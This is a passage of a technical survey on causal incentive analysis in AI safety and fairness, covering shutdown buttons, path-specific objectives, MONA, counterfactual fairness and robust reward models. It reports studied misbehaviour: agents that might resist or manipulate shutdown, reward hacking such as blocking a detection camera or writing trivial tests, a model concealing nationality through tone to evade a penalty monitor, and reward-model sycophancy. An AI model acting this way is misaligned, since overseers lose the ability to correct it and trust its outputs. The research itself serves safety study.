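The grade predictor's response to race is a fault, but the designers of a system with a shutdown button want it to respond when somebody presses the button. Carey treats both as response incentives and uses the same test for each.

Suppose an agent observes the button and decides whether to continue a task. If its utility depends only on how much of the task it completes, the button carries no useful information. The link from the button to the decision is then unneeded, and some optimal policy ignores the button.

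To create a response incentive, designers can make the utility depend on something that pressing the button indicates, such as whether the user objects to the task. Suppose that continuing yields a utility of 1 if the user does not object and −10 if they do, while stopping yields 0. If the chance of an objection is 2 percent when nobody has pressed the button, continuing has an expected utility of 0.78. If the chance rises to 80 percent when somebody has pressed it, the expected utility falls to −7.8. Every optimal policy therefore continues until somebody presses the button.

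This relies on the agent having the right probabilities. Carey warns that an agent that learns what its user wants may still ignore or manipulate shutdown instructions if its initial assumptions are even slightly wrong. Designers also want the agent to have no instrumental control incentive on the button, since an agent with one might gain by preventing the user from pressing it. Even reliable obedience may not be enough, because the user might not press the button in time. Carey's guarantee against harm requires a cautious, obedient agent and a vigilant user.

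### What the tests cannot establish

The tests need a correct causal graph, and even experts who agree about the facts may draw different ones. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the program as maximizing reward, the future state of its environment can have an instrumental control incentive. If we instead model the part that picks the action as maximizing the estimate, the effect on the environment becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the program behaves identically.

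The tests also assume an optimal policy. A predictor trained on data from too few students may learn a chance association between gender and grades, even though the diagram rules out any incentive to use it.

Another difficulty arises when several policies are optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender that is trained to maximize watch time and can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch anything that matches their taste and anything addictive. Matching each user's taste serves users better, but always showing addictive content produces just as much watch time. The graph allows a response incentive on taste, yet there is none, because the addictive policy is also optimal and ignores taste.

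Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the graphs give only yes-or-no answers. A diagram looks the same whether changing a student's race would shift the predicted grade by ten points or by a tenth of a point. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that stops when somebody presses the button from one that speeds up.

When an agent makes several decisions, an analyst can hold all but one decision rule fixed or treat the agent's whole plan as a single decision. The first approach may be unrealistic, because the other rules might adapt. The second no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to, and it does not work when there are several agents. With several agents, extra information can even harm the agent that receives it, because an opponent who knows that the agent is better informed may become more cautious.

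Researchers have extended the test for value of information to agents that make several decisions, provided the agents never forget information that would still be useful. For agents that may forget such information, Carey proves only part of what a complete test would need.

### Side effects and intentions

"Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact", a revised and extended version of *Agent Incentives* in Carey's thesis, applies the definitions to sets of variables. This matters when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose a predictor receives a school's name and the school's unique identification number. One optimal policy uses only the name and another uses only the number, so neither input has a response incentive by itself. But every optimal policy responds to at least one of them, so the pair together has a response incentive.

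The revision also introduces impact incentives, which cover side effects. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from the value it would have under a baseline policy. An impact incentive is possible whenever both the variable and a utility are downstream of the decision in the graph, even if they lie on separate paths.

If calm users of the redesigned recommender clicked on 35 percent of polarising posts instead of 25, the new target would favour polarising posts for their direct appeal, and users would still become agitated. Their opinions would have an impact incentive, relative to a baseline of showing balanced posts, but no instrumental control incentive.

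If a designer added a penalty for moving opinions away from the baseline, the recommender would have an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because holding them in place would improve its score. Carey considers such a penalty suitable if designers want the recommender to counteract outside influences, such as content creators who push users towards extremism. If the only concern is manipulation by the recommender, he prefers a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to develop new interests.

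Ward and colleagues use the same models to define intention. In their simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be at least as good as the chosen one once it guaranteed that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to receive the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

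To apply this to the original recommender, suppose that balanced posts also agitated users. Balanced posts would then get 50 percent, more than the 45 percent for polarising posts, so the recommender intends to agitate users when it shows polarising posts.

The full definition of intention also covers agents with several reasons for acting and outcomes that depend on chance. Its graphical test is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives. However, intention concerns the reasons for a particular choice and depends on what the agent believes, so the analyst's own diagram may be the wrong one. Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour, which they apply to language models and to agents trained by trial and error. The two versions agree if the agent would still act optimally after relevant changes to its environment.

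### Diagrams drawn by language models

In all the work described so far, a researcher draws the diagram, but in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues had language models draw their own before acting. The model receives a task and a list of available actions, then builds the diagram using software that checks for errors such as cycles. The researchers add a text description of the diagram to the prompt and ask the model to consider the consequences of its next action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

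RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases in which an agent could write or run harmful code. Across four models, refusal rates were 22–42 percent with the benchmark's own safety prompt and 35–51 percent with causal influence prompting. The attack success rate fell from 43–60 percent to 34–52 percent. The models all date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

The software does not check whether the arrows are correct, and the method does not use any of the four incentive tests. The results therefore suggest that drawing a diagram helps a model identify risks, but they are not evidence about the theory of incentives.

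On a second benchmark, in which agents control a mobile phone, the method raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on high-risk tasks 54 percentage points above its rate with an existing safety prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also performed up to 14 percent worse on harmless tasks, mainly because they asked users for permission before reading text messages. The gains were smaller on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly harmful requests.

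## What did incentive analysis add to fairness research, and what did path-specific effects add to alignment?

Everitt and colleagues applied their incentive tests to counterfactual fairness, but they pointed out that one can also ask of any other kind of unfairness whether all optimal policies have it. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), Ashurst, Carey and colleagues asked this about gaps between groups. They studied what they call introduced unfairness, the disparity that a model adds to any already in its labels (the recorded outcomes it learns to predict). This is distinct from unfairness in the training data, which people often blame for an unfair model.

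### Measuring introduced unfairness

The measure starts from the difference between two groups' averages. For a variable V, the average total variation is

ATV(V) = E[V | A = 1] − E[V | A = 0].

The introduced total variation compares the size of this gap in the predictions Ŷ with its size in the labels Y:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|.

A positive value means that the model has widened the gap, and a negative value means that it has narrowed it.

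In Ashurst and colleagues' main example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test from their degree subject alone. Among men, 80 percent studied mathematics and 20 percent statistics, and the proportions are reversed among women. Mathematicians pass the test 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent.

The best predictor depends on the loss, which is the penalty for errors that training minimizes. Under squared error, the best predictor gives the chance of a pass, which is 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the best predictor picks the more likely result for each group, predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail.

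| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pass | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Average prediction, squared error | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Average prediction, zero-one loss | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the same labels and input, squared error reproduces the small gap in the labels, while zero-one loss multiplies it by 50, giving an introduced total variation of 0.588.

Equalized odds prevents this when the outcome is pass or fail. Suppose the model accepts, in both groups, a fraction t of the people who would pass and a fraction f of those who would fail. The gap in predictions is then (t − f) times the gap in the labels, so it cannot be larger. In the earlier cohort of applicants, t was 0.8 and f was 0.1, so a 30-point gap in pass rates became a 21-point gap in admission rates. A model can also violate equalized odds without widening the gap, as the squared-error hiring predictor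 does.

### When training favours a wider gap

Any badly built predictor can widen a gap. Ashurst and colleagues asked when every optimal predictor must do so, and answered with two tests on the causal graph:

- For an arbitrary loss, the incentive is possible exactly when the sensitive attribute is d-connected to an input that the predictor needs.
- For a loss that favours predicting the average outcome given the inputs, two more conditions must hold. The sensitive attribute must not itself be an input, and it must be d-connected to the utility once the inputs are known.

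Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, belong to the second, better-behaved class. The added conditions amount to the test for value of information, which determines whether the predictor would benefit from learning the attribute.

If the attribute is already an input, or tells us nothing more about the outcome once the inputs are known, the best prediction under squared error is the average outcome among people with the same inputs and attribute. Averaging those predictions over a group gives the group's true average, so the gap between groups is the same in the predictions as in the labels. In the hiring example, gender affects the test only through the degree, which the model observes, so squared error cannot introduce a gap.

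A second example shows what happens when the attribute would be useful. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half the men and half the women have high aptitude. Of people with high aptitude 95 percent pass the final test, and of the others 5 percent do, so the labels have no gender gap. The model sees only an initial test, which is biased. It passes all the men with high aptitude but only 90 percent of the women, along with 5 percent of everyone with low aptitude. Under squared error, the best predictions are:

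| | Without gender as an input | With gender as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the initial test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

When the model isn't given gender, its predictions have a gap of 0.04, even though the labels have none. A failed initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for a woman than for a man, and a model without gender as an input can't adjust for this. Adding gender removes the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works for every graph, as long as the loss is well behaved. Adding race to the linear formula had the same effect in the earlier car insurance example, and the proof also covers nonlinear relationships.

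The remedy equalizes averages but guarantees nothing for individuals. When the model is given applicants' gender, it assigns slightly lower scores to women who passed the initial test, which a talented woman might reasonably resent. The remedy can also fail if someone turns the scores into decisions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the music school would accept exactly those who passed the initial test, whether or not the model was given their gender, and the gap would be 0.05. Ashurst and colleagues suggest accepting each person with a probability equal to their score, which keeps the averages equal but makes admission partly a lottery. This problem does not arise when the output is naturally a quantity, such as an insurance payment.

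The graphical tests only establish that an incentive is possible. To see how often it occurs, Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables, 1,000 for each test. Among those that met the first condition, 20 percent had an introduced total variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. Among those that met the stricter conditions, 16 percent exceeded that threshold under a well-behaved loss. Random models may not resemble hiring or admissions, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. They do show that models often meet the graphical conditions without exceeding the threshold.

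This work clearly applies methods from incentive analysis to fairness research. Its proof that the first test is complete cites and adapts the construction that Everitt and colleagues used for response incentives. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, and Silvia Chiappa, one of the researchers behind path-specific counterfactual fairness, joined them on this one.

### Withhold the school or supply the attribute?

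Everitt and colleagues had recommended the opposite kind of change. For the university's grade predictor, they advised withholding the high school, and they warned that giving the redesigned predictor access to race would make it unfair again. The earlier numerical model, in which the two groups' average grades are 64 and 68, shows why the recommendations differ:

| Inputs | Predictions | Average squared error | Gap between groups | Counterfactually fair |
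|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 60 or 70 | 16.7 | 4 | No |
| Neither | 66 | 40.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Race | 64 or 68 | 36.7 | 4 | No |

The grades themselves have a gap of 4, so none of these predictors introduces any total variation. By Ashurst and colleagues' measure, the original design needed no correction, but only the second design is counterfactually fair.

The two measures also disagree in the music test, but in the opposite direction. Supplying gender removes the introduced gap, but the predictor remains counterfactually unfair. The predictor gives men a score of either 0.907 or 0.050 and women either 0.903 or 0.136, so switching a person's gender would always change their score. Withholding the initial test would satisfy both measures, because everyone would score 0.5, but it would raise the average squared error from 0.086 to 0.25.

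The choice therefore depends largely on whether the labels are fair. If they are, as in the music course, it makes sense to require that a model add no disparity of its own. But if garages overcharge one group and inflate its insurance claims, a model with no introduced total variation passes the whole overcharge on to customers in that group.

### Effects that move to another route

Carey and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work, and Ashurst and colleagues later supplied something close to it. Their path-specific introduced effect is the size of the sensitive attribute's effect on the predictions along chosen paths, minus the size of its effect on the labels. Training can favour such an effect exactly when one of the chosen paths runs from the attribute to the prediction through an input the predictor needs.

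Their example is a model that imitates human reviewers of job applications. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, then add a point for men and deduct one for women. Four fifths of the mathematicians are men, and four fifths of the statisticians are women. The model's only input is the degree, so it minimizes squared error by giving mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4.

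The model uses degree choice as a stand-in for gender. Degree choice has no effect on the reviewers' scores, but in the model's scores the route through it gives men a 0.72-point advantage. If an auditor regards this route as an acceptable way for gender to influence the score, the model would still seem to pass, because it uses nothing else. Introduced total variation would not reveal the problem either. It is −1.28, because the overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's.

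This is a concern for the path-specific methods fairness researchers had already developed. Ashurst and colleagues argue that constraints like Nabi and Shpitser's, which apply only to unacceptable routes, risk pushing the unwanted effect onto a route everyone has agreed to accept. An auditor should therefore compare each acceptable route in the model with the same route in the data before approving it.

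### Delicate state and path-specific objectives

Fairness research uses path-specific effects to study how a person's attribute affects a decision. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies them to how a decision's consequences affect the reward.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent that sets out to change it can easily do harm. The political opinions of a recommender's users are one example, because it may be unethical for designers to rank those opinions, let alone reward a program for producing the right ones. Other parts are delicate because the law forbids rewarding an agent for changing them, as with a market price, or because the agent could disable the reward by changing them, as with the program that calculates it.

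Instead of looking for a better reward, Farquhar and colleagues leave out whatever the agent gains by way of the delicate state. Let Z be that state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The agent maximizes

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

the utility that action a would bring if Z took the value it would have had under ā. Nothing the agent does can change Z_ā, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. In the earlier recommender example, this objective would cut the score of polarising posts from 45 percent to 25.

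Designers need an estimate of Z_ā, which they can get by simulating a policy they trust, applying a rule for how the state usually changes, or freezing the state at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals amount to one of these choices, including the click model that Everitt and colleagues suggested.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10. A person is standing on the short path, but the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long path, because in its calculation the short one stays blocked. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path too.

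Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Pearl for the definition of path-specific effects, but they cite no fairness research on the subject. The nearest precedent they mention is a medical study that Nabi and Shpitser wrote with Phyllis Kanki. On this evidence, path-specific objectives and path-specific fairness have a common source. However, path-specific objectives are unlikely to have been invented independently, because Carey and colleagues had discussed path-specific counterfactual fairness two years earlier, and Carey and Everitt worked on both projects.

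### The simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in an environment from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by acquiring users who are easier to predict.

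At each step of the simulation, a user of some type visits, the recommender picks a kind of article to put at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic always grows. This growth in interest represents the finding that people more readily believe a story they have seen before.

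An ordinary recommender in this environment learns only from its latest predictions, so training gives it no incentive to influence future users. Krueger and colleagues compared it with recommenders under population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, making small random changes to the copies' settings. The measure of success stayed the same, but selection favoured learners whose earlier recommendations had made their current users predictable. With 20 learners and a round of selection every 10 steps, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60 percent accurate.

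Krueger and colleagues isolated the mechanism in a simpler game. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and under ordinary training it did. Under population-based training with many agents, it often cooperated. An agent using Q-learning also cooperated often in three of five runs, without any selection among agents. This agent tended to repeat its last action, so it often cooperated twice in a row, and the delayed reward from the first time made cooperating again appear to earn more than it did.

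Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the users it has influenced are passed to another learner. This worked in the simple game, except in some cases with small populations, but it did not work in the recommender environment.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty, on the view that a service may try to win people back by being good. They used 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 copies of the environment, and ran 2,000 steps with 100 random starting points. They kept the way the recommenders learned and changed only the score for selecting among them, which now measured how well each would have done if users' interests had followed a default course.

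All three ways of estimating that course reduced the drift in interests by the end of training. Simulating a default policy of random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Farquhar and colleagues attribute its failure partly to the copies of the environment diverging over time, so that they no longer show what would have happened without the learner.

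But users' interests still drifted under the new objective, and even when the recommendations were random, because in this environment reading any article increases the reader's interest in its topic. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topic, so it changes their interests even without an incentive to do so.

### Two conditions that are hard to meet

The first difficulty is that experiments cannot measure the new objective once an agent acts over more than one step. For example, loyalty after the first recommendation affects later clicks directly, because it determines who visits, and the objective should include this effect. Loyalty also affects later interests, because only visitors see articles, and the objective should exclude that effect. Calculating the objective therefore requires loyalty to have its actual value along the first route and its default value along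 the second in the same world, which no experiment can arrange.

The papers by Ashurst and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues both cite a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl for the exact conditions under which a path-specific effect can be determined from data. When those conditions don't hold, designers who control a simulator can still calculate the effect, and others can make further assumptions or approximate it. Even an inaccurate approximation removes the incentive as long as the estimate of the delicate state doesn't depend on the agent's action.

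The second difficulty is that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions with other aims are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is stable but can be manipulated to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people withstand influence from many directions. They offer no way to prove this, and the simulated users' interests were clearly unstable.

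They relate this requirement to an objection by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). Armstrong and Gorman imagine a mobile game that chooses opponents for a new player and earns money when the player buys weapons. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. If the player loses to someone with the mace, the player overrates maces and also begins to learn how to use one.

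Suppose the designers reward the game for the purchases the player would make with their original opinion of the weapons. The game must then predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but didn't overrate it. Its data include no such player, because opinion and skill always change together, so the data fit both a model in which opinion drives purchases and one in which skill does. If the game adopts the second model, it will predict that the player would buy the mace anyway, and it will keep choosing opponents who carry one. If opinion and skill do separate in a few unusual players, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, the game may base its treatment of everybody on them.

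Carey and colleagues had briefly given a similar warning in the paper that Armstrong and Gorman criticized, writing that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. Researchers from the incentives project replied to the objection online. They agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even without an incentive to do so, and said they had adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" to make this distinction clear. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

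Fairness researchers face the same problem when they delete a sensitive attribute but leave a proxy for it among the inputs. In the player example, the player's new skill is the proxy for the changed opinion.

### Limiting how far ahead an agent plans

A later method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), avoids having to decide which parts of the world are delicate. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would increase the reward alone.

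In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize the present reward plus all expected future rewards. Under MONA, it maximizes

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

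MONA's central theorem uses the graphical test for instrumental control incentives from Everitt and colleagues' incentive analysis. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control any later state or reward. A MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current state and its two current rewards, because no path leads from later events to anything it maximizes. It may therefore still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The MONA paper also describes the recommender that maximizes predicted clicks as a special case of its method.

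The MONA experiments used three settings, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. In another setting, a simulated agent earned points for pushing blocks into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

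The third setting is a fairness problem. The model first summarized each invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

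Under ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than the financial information alone allowed, while the penalties stayed close to zero. The model had learned to describe the same facts more favourably for one nationality than for the other, and to use that tone when making the decision. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed and was about as high as a reviewer could achieve without using nationality.

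This check is a counterfactual test like those fairness researchers use, although the paper cites no fairness research for it. It is also an easy case, because the applications were synthetic and nationality affected nothing else in them.

The penalty may have had little to do with the concealment. In one run the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

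The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the summaries began to convey nationality again. The copy could pick up hints about nationality, so summaries that contained them received approval.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected answers. It also keeps a system from learning good strategies that no overseer would have recognized. The researchers cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. For these reasons, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

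Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest a further risk. Their agents also learned only from immediate rewards, but selecting among them was enough to bring back long-term behaviour. A developer who trained several models with MONA and kept those with the best eventual results could restore the incentive that the training had removed.

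## Can counterfactual fairness methods make language models and their reward models more reliable?

Fairness researchers were already running tests like MONA's nationality check on text classifiers in 2018. Alignment researchers now use the same idea to test whether a reward model responds to an answer's quality or to something correlated with it, such as length.

### Swapping identity words

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied programs that flag toxic comments on internet forums. Their ordinary model gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Words such as "gay" appeared unusually often in the toxic training examples, so the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

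Applying Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness here would require a causal model of how people come to write comments. Garg and colleagues used a simpler rule, which requires that the score change by no more than a small amount when one identity word is swapped for another. This avoids the dispute over whether anyone can switch a person's race, because the test changes only a word. But it misses many counterfactuals. For example, a single swap can turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church", but not into "Jews go to temple".

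They trained models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity word with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data, with their labels unchanged. Logit pairing, which they borrowed from research on adversarial attacks, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ × the average of |g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here g is the model's raw score, x is a comment, x′ is a randomly swapped copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the average change in predicted toxicity from swapping words in non-toxic comments.

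| | Words used in training | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Overall performance barely changed, but the second column is discouraging. The models had mostly learned to ignore the words on a list.

Swapping one identity word for another should sometimes change the toxicity score, because "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and the strongest logit-pairing model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these were toxic only because of the group they named. Applying the logit-pairing penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem, because the model still learned to represent all identity words in nearly the same way, including in toxic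 comments.

### From identity words to any irrelevant feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, extended the requirement from identity words to any feature Z that should not affect a prediction. Under this requirement, called counterfactual invariance, changing Z alone must never change the output of the predictor f:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

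where X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z. If Z is a sensitive attribute, they note, this is counterfactual fairness.

Rewriting texts to change only one feature is often hard, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that they could measure in ordinary data. They found that this consequence depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

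Shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, so the text causes the label. Suppose a review's sentiment should not affect its predicted helpfulness, but books attract both warmer reviews and more generous voters. The parts of the text that sentiment does not influence are connected to sentiment only through the votes, which are a collider and so block the path. An invariant predictor uses only those parts, so it must give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity.

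In contrast, a film reviewer forms an opinion and then writes a text explaining it, so the label causes the text. Suppose genre should not affect the predicted rating, and 70 percent of comedy reviews are positive but only 40 percent of horror reviews are. A predictor that uses only the praise and complaints in a review is invariant to genre, yet it gives comedies higher ratings on average. Its predictions need to be independent of genre only among reviews with the same true rating, a condition called equalized odds.

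Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a training penalty using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The unconditional penalty compares all texts with Z = 0 to all texts with Z = 1, and the conditional penalty compares them separately within each label.

In their experiments with BERT, an early language model, they altered the spelling of "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews so that it carried information about the star rating, then switched the spelling at test time. With the conditional penalty, which matches the causal direction in this data, 1.4 percent of predictions flipped. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8 percent, and strong unconditional penalties also reduced accuracy. On real reviews where the label caused the text, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped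 adjectives than it was with no penalty.

The matching penalty also made predictors more reliable on data that differed from the training set. When the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness was the reverse of that in the training data, an ordinary predictor of helpfulness did worse than chance. Predictors with the matching penalty did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data that resembled the training set.

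However, independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives the independence conditions for more general causal graphs and describes them as one of the only testable implications of invariance. Suppose half of short answers and half of long answers are correct. A reward model gives 1 point to correct short answers and incorrect long ones, and 0 to the rest. Scores have the same distribution at both lengths, so the unconditional penalty is zero. But padding a short answer into a long one, without changing whether it is correct, flips its score. Similar examples show that the conditional penalty has the same flaw.

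### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this method to the reward models used in RLHF. They cite Veitch and colleagues for the definition of invariance, the division of a text into parts that Z does and does not influence, and the idea of enforcing independence. Veitch and colleagues had already connected their definition to Kusner's, so a chain of citations links fairness research to reward modelling.

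Their training loss is the usual one for human comparisons plus

λ × the sum of MMD(P_m, P_m′) over all pairs of bins m and m′.

For length, each bin holds answers of similar length, and P_m is the distribution of reward scores in bin m. They tested this unconditional version and a conditional one that applies the penalty separately to answers people chose and answers people rejected.

To test for sycophancy, they used questions in which the user hesitantly suggests the right answer. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones, then trained a reward model on this data and used it to train Llama-3 8B. When the reward model was an ordinary one, all 50 answers sampled from Llama were sycophantic by this measure on 93 percent of the test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered that share to 63 percent, and the conditional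 penalty lowered it to 20 percent.

Veitch and colleagues' analysis suggests why the conditional version did better. The researchers had fixed which answer was preferred before they added the phrase, so the label influenced the text. Of the answers with the phrase, 80 percent were preferred, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Even a reward model that judged correctness perfectly would therefore give higher scores, on average, to answers with the phrase, and the unconditional penalty would count this difference as an error.

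In ordinary preference data, people read the answers before they choose. With this kind of data, the unconditional version discriminated least by race, gender and age. It scored 0.058 on a test where 0 means these traits have no effect on decisions, compared with 0.084 for the conditional version and 0.121 for an ordinary reward model. But causal direction does not explain every result. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most but lowered average accuracy from about 74 to 59 percent, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88 percent.

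Length is harder, because careful writers may write longer and better answers. If 70 percent of long answers and 50 percent of short ones are correct, the unconditional penalty discourages a reward model from tracking correctness. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when a common cause links the irrelevant feature to the useful parts of the text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless got better results with both penalties than with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty.

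Both penalties also require someone to name the irrelevant features in advance, and training may exploit one that nobody named. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the features that should matter. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list these features, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and to rewrite answers so that one feature gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better answer in each pair.

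Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss for such a pair is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is smallest when d = 0.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome ranked 87.8 percent of the answer pairs in a standard benchmark correctly, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary reward model and 82.5 percent for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 ways of altering the inputs without changing their meaning. But these alterations still cut Crome's accuracy by about 20 percent, only slightly less than the 22 percent for RRM.

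Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, such rewrites let a reward model identify the relevant features. The proof assumes that improving a relevant feature does not change an irrelevant one. In practice, a clearer answer may also be longer, which is one reason they added the pairs with unrelated questions.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, another method that does not require naming the irrelevant features. It splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. A small added network, called an adversary, learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. Training reverses the adversary's learning signal before passing it to the rest of the model, which therefore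 learns to keep information that predicts preferences out of the non-causal part. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the model cannot simply discard information.

Yang and colleagues repeated the flattery test with a different stock phrase, again attached mostly to preferred answers. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points. CausalRM's scores also varied little with answer length on mathematics problems. A language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 percent of problems from the familiar datasets, compared with 67.8 percent for an ordinary reward model and 72.5 percent for the best alternative.

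These results are better than the method's design suggests. The adversary removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts preferences. If raters favour long answers, length predicts their preferences, so the adversary pushes length into the causal part, where it can affect the reward. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, but nothing in the training objective identifies length as irrelevant.

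### Fairness limits on reward models

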